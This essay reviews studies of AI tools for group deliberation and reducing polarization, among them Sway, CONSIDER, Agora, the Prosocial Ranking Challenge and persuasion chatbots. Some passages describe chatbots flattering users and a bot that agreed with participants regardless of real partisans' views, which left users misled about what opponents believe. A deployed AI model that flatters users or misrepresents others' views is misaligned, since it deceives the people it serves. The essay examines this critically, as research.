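If four neighbours would all accept speed bumps but each assumes the others wouldn't, a tool can solve this coordination problem by showing them what they share, without persuading anyone. Enríquez and colleagues consider generating a statement riskier, because the tool may take over reasoning that citizens should do themselves. The group could then reach agreement without the learning that makes people value it and stand by it.

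The distinction between expressing existing agreement and creating it is useful, but who wrote a statement doesn't reliably show which has happened. Members of the Habermas Machine's groups usually reported no change in their position, so the machine may often have put existing agreement into words. A tool that only displays people's own comments can also create agreement, if it labels one of them "supported by 80% of residents" and others go along with it. Many processes both express and create agreement, including the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues.

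A better test would be to ask people privately, before they see any statement, what they would accept. If all four neighbours had already said they would accept speed bumps, a statement proposing them would reflect existing agreement, whoever wrote it. If they accepted speed bumps only after reading the statement, the tool helped produce the agreement, and it would be worth asking how.

### Voices from outside the room

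Charts and rewordings can't help a group understand people who are absent, such as the bakery's staff. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried to address this problem at a three-day student assembly on campus sustainability. The 19 students had volunteered, so nearly all already cared about the issue.

The tool transcribed each small group's discussion and invented three people whom the decisions might affect, with a background story for each. One common character was the owner of a small local business. When the group chose a character, the tool listed what that person might dispute and what the discussion had left out. Some groups then added questions to their list for an expert panel, including how the university's policies would affect nearby businesses.

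Students' empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability rose from 4.84 before the assembly to 5.53 after the activity. But the study had no comparison group, and the students had been talking to each other all day, so Fulay and Roy don't credit the tool with the whole change. The added questions are better evidence of the tool's effect, since it had raised those concerns during the session.

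Still, a plausible character can misrepresent the people it stands for. Language models are less accurate about minority opinions and can turn groups into caricatures. One student feared that the tool might become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". The neighbours could reasonably use an invented baker's assistant to notice that nobody had asked the staff, and then ask them.

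Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, built a training tool from interviews with real people. An AI interviewer recorded 90 Americans talking about their lives, the minimum wage and whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. Students write a policy, and a language model predicts how much each interviewee would support it. The students can then hear clips of each interviewee's reasons, revise the policy and see how the predictions change.

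In a trial with 44 students, one condition offered the clips and profiles, while the other showed only the spread of predicted support. Students with the clips rated their understanding of others at 5.60, compared with 4.72 for those without (d = 0.82). Their policies also acknowledged other perspectives more often, with an average score of 0.59 compared with 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Predicted support ended up at about 70% to 75% whether students saw only the numbers or the clips as well, so students could win just as much support without learning why people disagreed. One student who saw only the numbers described adding more and more neutral words to "mask the meaning" of a policy. The trial was small, but it shows that a tool that tracked only support would have missed what the clips added.

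Agora uses real people's voices, but a model selects the clips to support its prediction of each interviewee's position. Its predictions matched interviewees' original positions 82% of the time, which implies that it misplaced about 16 of the 90. When the prediction is wrong, a student might hear a supporter's doubts edited into a case against the policy. Students were also competing for a $50 bonus for the most popular policies, which gave them a reason to study opponents, but mainly to win them over.

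### Is the understanding real, and does it last?

Most of this evidence is people's reports about themselves or their partners. None of these experiments had opponents judge whether a participant could state the opponents' case fairly. Agora came closest by scoring what students wrote, but the students could see the interviewees' reasons as they wrote.

The results also don't show how long any understanding lasts, because Li and colleagues, Argyle and colleagues, and Ravi and colleagues took their final measurements soon after people used the tools. If a tool is supposed to teach a skill, researchers could invite people back a month later to discuss a new policy without it. Former chatbot users who still anticipated objections would have retained what they learned.

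### When understanding deepens a disagreement

Understanding should weaken a disagreement that rests on a mistake. If Ana thinks Ben dislikes having children around, learning about his deliveries removes one reason to oppose him. But some mistakes make a dispute look smaller than it is. Suppose Ana assumes that Ben cares only about deliveries, so she offers to close the street at ten. She understands him better but is further from a deal with him once she learns that he thinks public roads should stay open to everyone, and would object even if he sold the bakery.

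Learning someone's reasons can also make a person respect a view less. One Agora student found opponents' positions understandable when they came from experience, but called it "just unreasonable" to say that low-paid workers didn't work hard enough. The student may have judged that argument unfairly, or may have understood it well and rejected it.

Stronger disagreement isn't evidence of understanding either. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who wrote alone became slightly more extreme than video watchers (d = 0.14) without reporting a better understanding of the other side. Like-minded groups also grew more extreme as they talked, from 2.08 to 2.39 on a scale with a maximum of 3, with no opponent present. A designer therefore needs to know both how far apart Ana and Ben are and whether Ana can state Ben's view accurately. If learning what Ben really thinks would widen the gap, a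 tool that counts every wider gap as a failure would score better if Ana never learned it.

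## Can a tool make people disagree better?

Ana and Ben may disagree more after a conversation and still have argued well. But a tool's makers could call any quarrel a success unless "better disagreement" means something an observer can check. Four criteria cover most of what these tools are meant to achieve.

| Criterion | A way to check it | What could inflate the result |
|---|---|---|
| People find the real point of difference | Ana and Ben each write down privately what they disagree about, and the answers match | The tool gives both of them the wording |
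| People give reasons and answer them | Whoever raised an objection says whether anyone dealt with it | Polite people accept token replies |
| Dissenters speak | Researchers compare people's private views with what they say in the group | The tool prompts people to speak, but nobody listens |
| People are willing to talk again | Organizers invite everyone back and count who comes | The first discussion avoided the dispute |

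The first criterion is easy to overlook. If Ana thinks the dispute is about delivery times and Ben thinks it is about who may use a public road, they can exchange good reasons without answering each other. None of the criteria requires anyone to change position.

### CONSIDER: arguing with an invented opponent

CONSIDER, the Oxford prototype that generates an opponent for its user, is meant for "radical moral disagreements". Hohnen-Ford and colleagues take the term from a 2025 paper by Lyreskog and colleagues, which lists seven features of such disputes. Incompatible moral views clash, often over a decision that binds everyone. The conflict persists even under good conditions for dialogue, stirs emotions tied to people's identities, and pushes positions towards two extremes. People try to silence or stigmatize the other side, the conflict disrupts communities, and the parties disagree about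 evidence and whom to trust. Disputes about abortion and immigration often fit this description, but the neighbours' dispute about their street so far does not.

A user goes through five stages:

1. The user picks a topic from a list and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
2. A chatbot asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects.
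3. A second AI agent uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent, with core values, commitments the opponent won't give up, and the main reason for rejecting the user's view.
4. A third agent argues from that profile. It also asks questions and tries to work out whether the two sides differ over facts or over which values come first.
5. Other models analyse the transcript. They list points of agreement and disagreement, show which moral themes came up, and assess the user's "epistemic humility", meaning how far the user admitted uncertainty and took counterarguments seriously.

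Writing the profile before the argument starts is meant to stop the opponent from drifting towards the user's views. Chatbots tend to flatter. *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery* (Sparks, 2026) reports on a study in *Science* which found that flattery can make people more certain they are right and less willing to repair relationships after a disagreement.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues aim for "value clarification", in which users come to see what they are committed to and where an opponent's commitments differ. This follows Mill's argument that opposition benefits even a person who turns out to be right. The researchers don't count movement to the middle of a scale as success, because several coherent moral outlooks can support opposite answers to the same question, and the midpoint may be a position that none of them supports. People with moderate views can also be hostile to each other.

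Sixteen experts tried the CONSIDER prototype in February 2026 and listed risks in their seminar. No study has yet measured whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values or makes people more willing to face a real opponent. The prototype relies entirely on prompts to an older model, Llama 3, and can't look anything up, so it may not challenge a user's false statistic.

Some of the risks are to the user's own thinking. People might come to prefer the machine to human opponents because arguing with it carries no social risk, and the tool would then fail the fourth criterion. They might replace their own words with the chatbot's summary of their beliefs. Being challenged might harden their convictions or, on a painful subject, distress them. The invented opponents might also reflect a narrow range of moral views, and the tool might encourage people to treat a social problem as a technical one.

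Users may also try to win. An AI that never concedes encourages this, but one that concedes quickly doesn't challenge them. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) describes an experiment comparing an AI partner that persistently tried to win with one that looked for common ground without necessarily compromising. It reports that the dialogue's effects on attitudes between groups depended on its design. CONSIDER's humility assessment might create another contest, since users could improve their assessment by adding "I may be wrong" to every message.

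### Helping a lone dissenter

A private argument with a chatbot can't help a person who is afraid to speak in a meeting. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways for AI to support such a person during a group discussion. The study had 96 Korean participants in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" assigned at random. The groups used text chat to discuss workplace decisions, such as whom to promote to team leader. The instructions gave seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and juniors reasons to prefer a bold one. Seniors also believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus, so disagreeing with them seemed risky.

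Every group completed one 20-minute task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted a counterargument to the majority every eight turns, usually as a gentle question. In the other half, the AI also did this, but the junior could send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this channel. Lee and colleagues expected the channel to make juniors feel safer, because seniors couldn't tell a relayed objection from one the AI had invented.

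| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments plus relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

With counterarguments alone, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalized, and some described the atmosphere as more open. They didn't feel any safer disagreeing. With relayed messages, they felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied than with no AI.

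Lee and colleagues say that the relay increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors didn't send more messages, and although they typed more characters, the difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The difference probably arose because a relayed message was a junior's own idea. Seniors often ignored the AI, and one said that its words "carry less weight" because it wasn't a person. If the AI had invented the objection, ignoring it harmed nobody, and the junior had at least seen that dissent was possible. But a junior whose objection was relayed watched the group dismiss their own idea and couldn't defend it without revealing that it was theirs. One junior had expected the idea to get more recognition coming from the AI and felt "a little intimidated" when it didn't.

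The relay was also harder to use. Juniors had to follow the chat, write privately and wait up to eight turns, by which time the discussion might have moved on. One complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal. Lee and colleagues suggest letting people preview and edit the wording and choose when it appears. They also suggest requiring each member to reply briefly to a counterargument before the group votes, which would directly serve the second criterion.

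Only about a dozen juniors tried each version, and they were defending preferences the researchers had given them. An employee with real knowledge of a safety problem might accept being ignored in return for anonymity. The final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, so it is unclear whether the counterarguments gave juniors a fairer hearing or only made losing more pleasant.

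### AI devil's advocates

Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. According to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people in this role struggle to argue for things they don't believe, so their objections can be superficial. A language model has no reputation in the group to protect and can produce an objection on demand. The paper also cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved group decisions under the right conditions, but notes that such research has concentrated on tasks with checkable answers.

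In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, the facilitator worked with a group choosing the best job applicant. Its devil's-advocate prompt told it to identify the group's current favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words, without inventing facts or saying which qualities mattered most. Challenging the favourite was only one of the facilitator's three tasks, so its overall result wouldn't show what the challenges contributed.

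*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) offers better evidence on questions with no right answer. In two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people, groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. At two, five and eight minutes, a bot in some groups added arguments that nobody had made. This broadened the range of arguments, even when the bot was labelled as AI. So the label doesn't make an AI's contributions useless, although the seniors in Lee and colleagues' study, who also had power and a preferred option to defend, used it as a reason to ignore them.

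A wider range of arguments doesn't show that anyone answered them. An AI devil's advocate can also raise only the objections its model generates, so it might raise the issue of ambulances with the neighbours but never mention Carla's father.

### Sway: pairing students who disagree

Cullen and DiBella, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, describe Sway in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement*. An instructor sets a topic, students record their opinions, and the platform pairs those who disagree for a private text chat. An AI called Guide asks hard questions, brings out hidden assumptions and points out inconsistencies. If a student writes something unconstructive, Sway suggests a rewording. If Sway pairs two students who agree, one plays devil's advocate with Guide's help.

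Most students like Sway. Heterodox Academy, which helps develop the platform, reports in *Sway* (2026) that more than 11,000 students have used it. It also reports that 92% felt comfortable sharing honest opinions and 93% felt respected by their partner. At one college, 91% felt comfortable voicing their genuine views, but only 60% rated the tool "good" or "awesome" (Bowdoin, 2026).

These ratings concern how the conversation felt. *Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills to College Students?* (Carlson, 2026) describes an early pilot in which 120 people talked for 30 minutes with someone who held opposing views. Afterwards, they reported being more open to opposing views and better able to understand people they disagreed with. *The Disagreement Lab* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) quotes Cullen as saying that the quality of the other side's reasons surprised close to half of participants in almost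 14,000 conversations.

Sway also measures understanding more directly, by quizzing students on their partner's arguments after the chat. But Heterodox Academy's overview leads with opinion change instead of quiz scores, which is odd because Sway's makers define success as understanding. It reports that 56% of students who started with an extreme view ended with a more moderate one, and that students were nearly five times as likely to moderate an extreme view as to harden a moderate one.

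The fivefold figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. Suppose 100 students start with extreme views and 500 don't. If 56 of the first group moderate and 56 of the second become extreme, the first rate is five times the second, but the number of extreme views hasn't changed. The overview also reports a net fall of 23% in the share of extreme positions, which this limit can't explain. But it describes no control group, so students might have moderated just as much after thinking about the topic on their own. AVDF's *Faculty Use AI to Strengthen Civil Discourse in Higher Education* (2026), from a foundation that funds Sway, says a large study will examine openness, understanding and confidence.

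One commenter on Cullen and DiBella's post objected that text chat removes much of what makes disagreement hard in person, and that surveys can't show whether students have become better at disagreeing. Cullen replied that much study and work happens in text, and that he and DiBella planned to test whether the skills transfer. He added that the human assistants in his own course had cost about $40,000 in wages, so most instructors are choosing between an AI facilitator and little or no facilitation. This is a good argument for trying Sway, but it doesn't show that the skills transfer.

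*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) offers evidence on willingness to talk again. It reports that AI message suggestions can reduce people's separation by opinion, though its 711 participants chatted in groups for four rounds of only three minutes each. Sway's makers could test this willingness by asking students, some weeks later, whether they wanted another partner who disagreed with them.

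### Mapping who has answered whom

A chat transcript makes it hard to see which objections are still open. An argument map shows claims as boxes and the relations between them as arrows. *GroundWork* (2026) traces the idea back to systems such as gIBIS, which represented a group's issues, positions and arguments as a network. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) describes LiteMap, a tool that gathers pro and con arguments from public debates. Cullen says Sway will eventually draw such maps while students talk.

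Language models can now draft argument maps. A prompt in *Graphionale* (2026) tells a model to find every claim in a text, shorten it, label it as a premise or conclusion, and draw arrows from premises to what they support. The prompt forbids arrows that show opposition. That suits a map of one person's reasoning, but a map of Ana and Ben's dispute would need to show which part of her plan he objects to.

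Once a map includes objections, a program can work out which arguments survive them. One method comes from a 1995 theory by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. In its most cautious version, the program accepts every argument that has no objections. It then rejects any argument that faces an accepted objection, and accepts any argument whose objections have all been rejected.

Suppose Ana proposes closing the street. Ben objects that the bakery needs its vans, and Ana answers that they could come before ten. If nobody challenges her answer, it stands, so Ben's objection falls and the proposal stands. If Ben then says that his flour supplier can't come before noon, his new point stands and Ana's answer falls, so his first objection stands again and the proposal falls.

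Suppose they settle the question of deliveries, and Ben says that public roads should stay open to everyone. Ana replies that children's safety comes first. If each claim counts as an objection to the other, neither is accepted or rejected, and the proposal stays undecided. The map meets the first criterion because it shows where they really disagree. To find out whether the map helped, a researcher could give it to some groups and not others, then ask everyone privately what the dispute was about.

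### KITA AI: reporting that nobody agreed

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applies Dung's theory to policy advice. One component of the system lists people a policy would affect, each with a demographic background and a set of values. Language models play these people and argue. Every objection has to quote the argument it targets, and an objection that nobody answers counts as conceded. The system then uses the map of arguments to work out whether any proposal has survived.

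If the debate ends without agreement, KITA AI reports the disagreement as a result and explains it. Its reports assess each proposal under several value systems, including philosophical traditions and the United Nations' development goals. A report on the street might show the council that both sides accept the traffic count but disagree about whether safety or access comes first. The council would learn more from this than from a statement such as "our street should be safe and convenient for everyone".

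However, the people in the debate are simulated, so the models may have produced the disagreement themselves. Shao had language models replay a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and they stuck to their assigned opinions more firmly than the students had. On a logic puzzle with a right answer, the models agreed too much. The classroom comparison covered only 20 students, but it suggests that neither agreement nor deadlock among models is a reliable guide to what people would do. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that officials shouldn't treat the output as a public consultation. Their paper describes the system but doesn't test whether it improves decisions. The same method might be more useful with arguments from real residents.

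### Who decides what counts as a good argument?

A tool that tries to improve arguments needs a standard for judging them. *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents* (2026) includes a prompt with three criteria for an argument's strength: its relevance, the link between evidence and claim, and whether the student anticipates rebuttals. The prompt also defines "too little conflict" as when two students have not questioned each other or defended their own positions. These rules are sensible for a class, but they raise Young's worry about personal stories again.

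Carlson calls a related danger "tone policing", in which an AI coach accepts only one cultural style of constructive speech. Sway lets students reject a suggested rewording, but refusing has a small drawback because it brings Guide into the conversation.

Even-handedness also involves judging which views are legitimate. The philosopher Patrick Lin, commenting on Cullen and DiBella's post, asked whether an AI would accept every side of a dispute as legitimate, including the claim that some group of people is subhuman. Having an instructor or a council choose the question deals with the worst cases and makes a named person responsible for the choice.

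Designers can also leave more of the judging to participants. A tool could ask Ben whether Ana's reply dealt with his objection, and if not, why not, instead of scoring the reply itself. Ben might be stubborn, but the others could see his explanation and judge it for themselves.

### Do articulate people gain most?

People who are used to arguing will find it easier to give reasons and rebut objections. A rule that treats unanswered objections as conceded adds to their advantage, because Ben could lose the point about his vans by failing to think of a reply in time. With human participants, a tool should mark unanswered objections as open.

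Written discussion can narrow the gap between confident and hesitant speakers. One student told Sway's makers that typing allowed more time to organize an opinion than speaking in class. Guide can also ask a hesitant student to finish a half-formed argument. But the relay experiment is a reason not to let a tool speak for people. A tool could help Carla express her point while leaving her name on it and letting her reject any change. Researchers should report results separately for confident and hesitant speakers, since a higher average could come entirely from the confident ones.

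### Is the invented opponent a caricature?

Carlson argues that a model playing a political opponent draws on media portrayals and online arguments, which tend towards extremes. Students may leave with a more distorted picture of the other side than they had before. CONSIDER's fixed profile doesn't solve this, because a character can be consistent and still be a caricature.

A better safeguard is to have several people who hold the view check the profile, just as Ben would check Ana's summary of his case. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also present CONSIDER as preparation for talking to people, not a replacement for it. But people may need feedback as well as an opponent to prepare. Carlson cites a negotiation-training study in which people who practised against an AI improved only if they received targeted feedback between rounds. Where real opponents are available, as in a classroom, pairing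 people avoids the problem.

### What if the group has to decide?

The council needs an answer, and a clear account of why the neighbours disagree doesn't provide one. Good disagreement therefore can't be the only objective for a group with a decision to make. This objection is much weaker if the group combines discussion with a vote, a deadline or an official who has to choose.

The decision rule then determines how much the dissent can achieve. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, three people shared a preference and controlled the junior's bonus, and better counterarguments could change neither fact. Ben could also lose a vote after a discussion that met all four criteria. But if the group had recorded which objections it answered and which it overruled, he could ask the council to reconsider when the flour arrived at noon and the van couldn't get in.

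## Does aiming at less hostility or less extreme views work?

Ben has a better chance of a second hearing about his noon deliveries if his neighbours are still willing to meet with him. Many tools therefore aim to reduce polarization. But a tool can reduce affective polarization (hostility towards the other side) without changing issue polarization (how extreme people's views are), or the reverse.

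Two more pairs of residents show why. Ella and Frank both want their street closed at weekends and disagree only about Friday evenings, but they support rival parties, and each thinks the other's party is a danger to the country. Grace wants the street closed permanently, and Hugo wants no restrictions at all, but they have argued about it over dinner for years.

| | Positions (0 = never close, 10 = always close) | Distance | Warmth towards each other (0–100) |
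|---|---|---|---|
| Ella and Frank | 5 and 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Grace and Hugo | 10 and 0 | 10 | 75 |

A tool that targets issue polarization would focus on Grace and Hugo, even though they can already hold a conversation, and would do almost nothing for Ella and Frank, who can't. A tool that targets affective polarization would focus on Ella and Frank instead.

### Six months of altered feeds

The largest field test of this objective changed what people read rather than how they discussed it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a browser extension altered volunteers' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning the US presidential election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the other volunteers each got one of five algorithms.

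| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
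| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets with varied leanings | −0.044 |

Across all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the feeling thermometer, people rated the other party more warmly and their own less warmly, which narrowed the gap between the two ratings by 1.5 degrees.

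This is a very small effect. If you picked one person with an altered feed and one from the control group at random, the person with the altered feed would be less polarized about 51% of the time. The researchers note that the American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of growth.

The effect could also be due to chance. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and if nothing had changed, ten independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. The finding is more believable because the estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction and other experiments found similar effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved polarizing posts down people's X feeds for ten days and found a reduction of 2.1 degrees. Their figure is larger, but it comes from one platform and a much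 shorter period, so it doesn't show that their method is better.

Two algorithms worked on their own, as the table shows. The results don't establish that a feed has to hide outrage as well as promote kindness. Uprank Bridging, which only promotes kindness, had no significant effect, while the version that also hides outrage did, but their results were too close together to distinguish statistically.

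Empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence didn't change. Neither did knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained more of it. Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. That index combines bad experiences, such as seeing content that seemed harmful to the world, with good ones, such as learning something useful, though the paper's summary describes the change as more negative experiences. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization without a significant decline in users' experience, which makes it the most attractive of the five.

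Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 answered the last survey. Dropout was similar in every group, so the comparison is fair, but people willing to keep such an extension for months may be unusual. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people read social media on their phones. The researchers expect a bigger effect if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone, since users would then have a reason to write more constructively. Users would also have a reason to game the algorithm by adding phrases it scores as compassionate.

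### Five minutes with a simulated opponent

A single conversation has a much larger effect, measured immediately afterwards, than six months of altered feeds. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Americans talked to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. In one experiment, 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes either asking a "Republican" chatbot about environmental policy or debating with a chatbot whether cats are better than dogs. The first group then rated Republicans 9.75 degrees warmer than the second did (d = 0.46).

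A week later, the difference was about one degree, which could easily be chance (d = 0.05). When the researchers added the follow-up from a similar experiment, a small difference remained (d = 0.12), mainly among the more extreme partisans, but this analysis was exploratory. A chatbot is cheap enough to use every week, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would build up a lasting effect.

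The conversations did influence a real choice. Another 1,069 people, from both parties, chatted about immigration with an opposing bot or about pets. They then had to choose whether to spend three minutes talking to a real supporter of the other party or reflecting on their own death. Of those who had discussed immigration, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed pets. Everyone had to do what they chose, so this is better evidence than a survey answer.

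Lira Luttges and colleagues think information mattered more than friendliness. Democrats had greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying green products. On a five-point scale of such concern, Republicans averaged 3.7 and the bot scored 3.1. The bot was a poor likeness of Republicans, but it was still closer to the truth than most Democrats' guesses, which improved after they talked to it.

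Conversations between people seem to work differently. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) found that supporters of opposing parties warmed to each other after describing their perfect day, but not after discussing their disagreements. Perhaps people find it easier to consider an opposing argument when nobody is there to judge them.

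Another chatbot experiment suggests that surprise matters more than the absence of a human. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue of their choice with a bot. The researchers separately varied which party the bot supported and whether it agreed with the participant, and compared each version with a bot that supported the participant's party and agreed with them.

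The gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 5.3 degrees when a bot from the other party agreed with them, mostly because they warmed to that party. It shrank by 3.1 degrees when a bot from their own party disagreed with them, mostly because they cooled towards their own party. A bot from the other party that disagreed also reduced the gap, by 3.0 degrees, but this effect disappeared among participants who had correctly identified the bot's position. Participants' policy positions hardly changed in any version. At least four weeks later, the effects on warmth had gone.

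The version that worked best is also the easiest to misuse. Its bot from the other party agreed with whatever the participant had said, whether or not many real supporters of that party would. Afterwards, participants thought the other party's views were about 11 points closer to their own than people in the comparison group did. Kim and colleagues used the bots to study how contact works and don't propose them as a remedy. But a company that optimized a chatbot for warmth could arrive at the same design, and its users might like their opponents more because they were misled about what those opponents believe.

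### Chatbots that argue people towards the middle

Other researchers have tried to make people's positions less extreme. They usually measure extremity as the distance between a person's answer and the midpoint of the scale:

extremity = |position − midpoint|

The midpoint of the street scale is 5, so Grace (at 10) and Hugo (at 0) both have an extremity of 5. If Hugo completely persuaded Grace, she would move to 0 and agree with him, but her extremity would still be 5 because the measure records only movement towards the middle.

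*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments in which 1,035 American adults talked with a chatbot. Each person's topic was the one of four issues, such as gun regulation or the war in Ukraine, on which their view was most extreme. In some conversations, the chatbot argued bluntly against that view. In others, it made counterarguments but also acknowledged the person's view and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters instead.

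Extremity fell by about 0.6 points on average, from roughly 4.1 out of a possible 5. That average includes the control group, who talked about firefighters, so the counterarguments can't explain the whole drop. The researchers had picked each person's most extreme answer, so some answers would probably have been milder the second time anyway. Compared with the control group, the counterarguments had a small effect (d = 0.27 for the listening bot and 0.28 for the blunt one). In the first experiment alone, the groups didn't differ significantly.

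The two bots changed opinions by about the same amount but affected feelings very differently. People who had talked to the listening bot felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them than the control group did (d = 0.23), and warmer than people who had talked to the blunt bot (d = 0.55). These figures imply that the blunt bot left people colder than a chat about firefighters would have. So a blunt bot can bring Ella closer to Frank's position while making her dislike him more. The researchers measured all this straight after the chat, so nobody knows how long either change lasted.

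Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found a similar separation in two experiments with 3,681 people. GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on how schools should handle political topics, and their positions moved an average of 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards their opponents'. One generic message worked about as well as one tailored to the reader or a six-turn debate.

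On immigration, though, people didn't see their opponents as more reasonable or more deserving of respect. Respect rose only after the interactive conversations about schools, perhaps because the AI often argued for tolerance in them. The assistant that reworded messages about gun regulation had the opposite effect, raising respect without changing positions. These results are strong evidence that designers have to choose which kind of polarization to reduce, because reducing one doesn't also reduce the other.

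### Does liking opponents more protect democracy?

Funders and researchers often worry about affective polarization because they think it makes people willing to break democratic rules. If Ella believes that Frank's party will ruin the country, she may excuse her own party for closing polling stations in his neighbourhood. If they are right, making her like Frank should make her more protective of his right to vote.

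Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested this reasoning and found that treatments that reliably reduced dislike of opponents did not reliably reduce anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or for candidates who break democratic rules. This makes sense if dislike and anti-democratic attitudes have different causes. Ella may come to like Frank but still support breaking the rules because she fears that his party will cheat first. Someone else could detest an opposing party and still defend its right to stand for election.

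Their later paper, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2024), compared ideas from many researchers and practitioners in a single experiment to find which ones help. Many treatments reduced animosity, and the most effective showed sympathetic people from the other party or stressed an identity that both sides share. Fewer reduced support for undemocratic practices. The most effective of those corrected false beliefs about what opponents want or warned of what happens when a democracy collapses. Anti-democratic attitudes can therefore change, but a designer who wants to change them should target and measure them directly.

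*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* found no change in support for violence, which fits this pattern but adds little to the evidence. The effect on hostility was so small that any resulting effect on support for violence would probably have been too small to detect.

### What can a move to the middle mean?

Suppose a chatbot has moved Grace from 10 to 7. She may have reconsidered, become tired or deferred to the chatbot. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues raised these explanations, and existing experiments only partly separate them. The chat about firefighters in Hruschka and Appel's experiments makes tiredness from typing less likely, although an argument is more tiring than a pleasant chat. People who had talked to the listening bot said they were more open to new information, which may indicate reconsideration. But the blunt bot moved opinions just as far, so openness can't be the whole explanation.

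Researchers could test whether Grace had reconsidered her view or merely deferred to the chatbot by varying the quality of its arguments. If bad arguments moved her as far as good ones, she would probably be deferring. Researchers could also ask her a month later what had changed her mind. If she could name the argument and explain why it persuaded her, the case that she had reconsidered would be much stronger.

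Even if people really reconsider their views, that doesn't make the middle the right place to end up. Where the middle is depends on how the ends of the survey's scale are labelled. Ben wants the street left as it is, which puts him at one end of a scale from "always close" to "never close". If "widen it for through traffic" replaced "never close", the same opinion would put him near the middle, and a depolarizing chatbot wouldn't try to change it.

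Some strong views are also justified. In the United States of 1850, a person whose position was halfway between abolishing slavery and keeping it would have left people enslaved. Hruschka and Appel say that reducing polarization isn't a worthwhile goal when one side holds racist, sexist or homophobic positions, or when a minority is fighting for equal rights. They chose issues such as the budget deficit, where they thought less extreme views would make cooperation easier. This is a sensible limit, but it means designers have to decide which disputes have a reasonable middle before anyone uses the tool.

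Hostility can be justified too. If a neighbour had told Carla that disabled people should live somewhere else, she would have good reason to be cold towards him. A tool that raised her warmth rating would be changing her attitude, when the problem is his view of disabled people.

### Is lower hostility a condition for everything else?

A defender of these tools can accept all of this and reply that people who can't bear each other won't talk at all, so they can't reach agreement, understand each other or argue well. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite research linking greater affective polarization to more self-censorship. Lira Luttges and colleagues directly measured people's reluctance to talk by offering them a choice between discussing immigration with the other side for three minutes and thinking about their own death for a period that was adjusted until the two options seemed equally bad.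 People found three minutes with a human opponent as bad as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, and three minutes with a chatbot as bad as 5.06 minutes.

This is a good argument for reducing hostility when hostility keeps people apart, and two studies support it. In the choice experiment, a short chat with a bot made people somewhat more willing to meet a real opponent. In Hruschka and Appel's study, the listening bot left people more willing than the blunt one did to talk to someone who disagreed with them (d = 0.29). But neither study tested whether the conversations that followed went any better.

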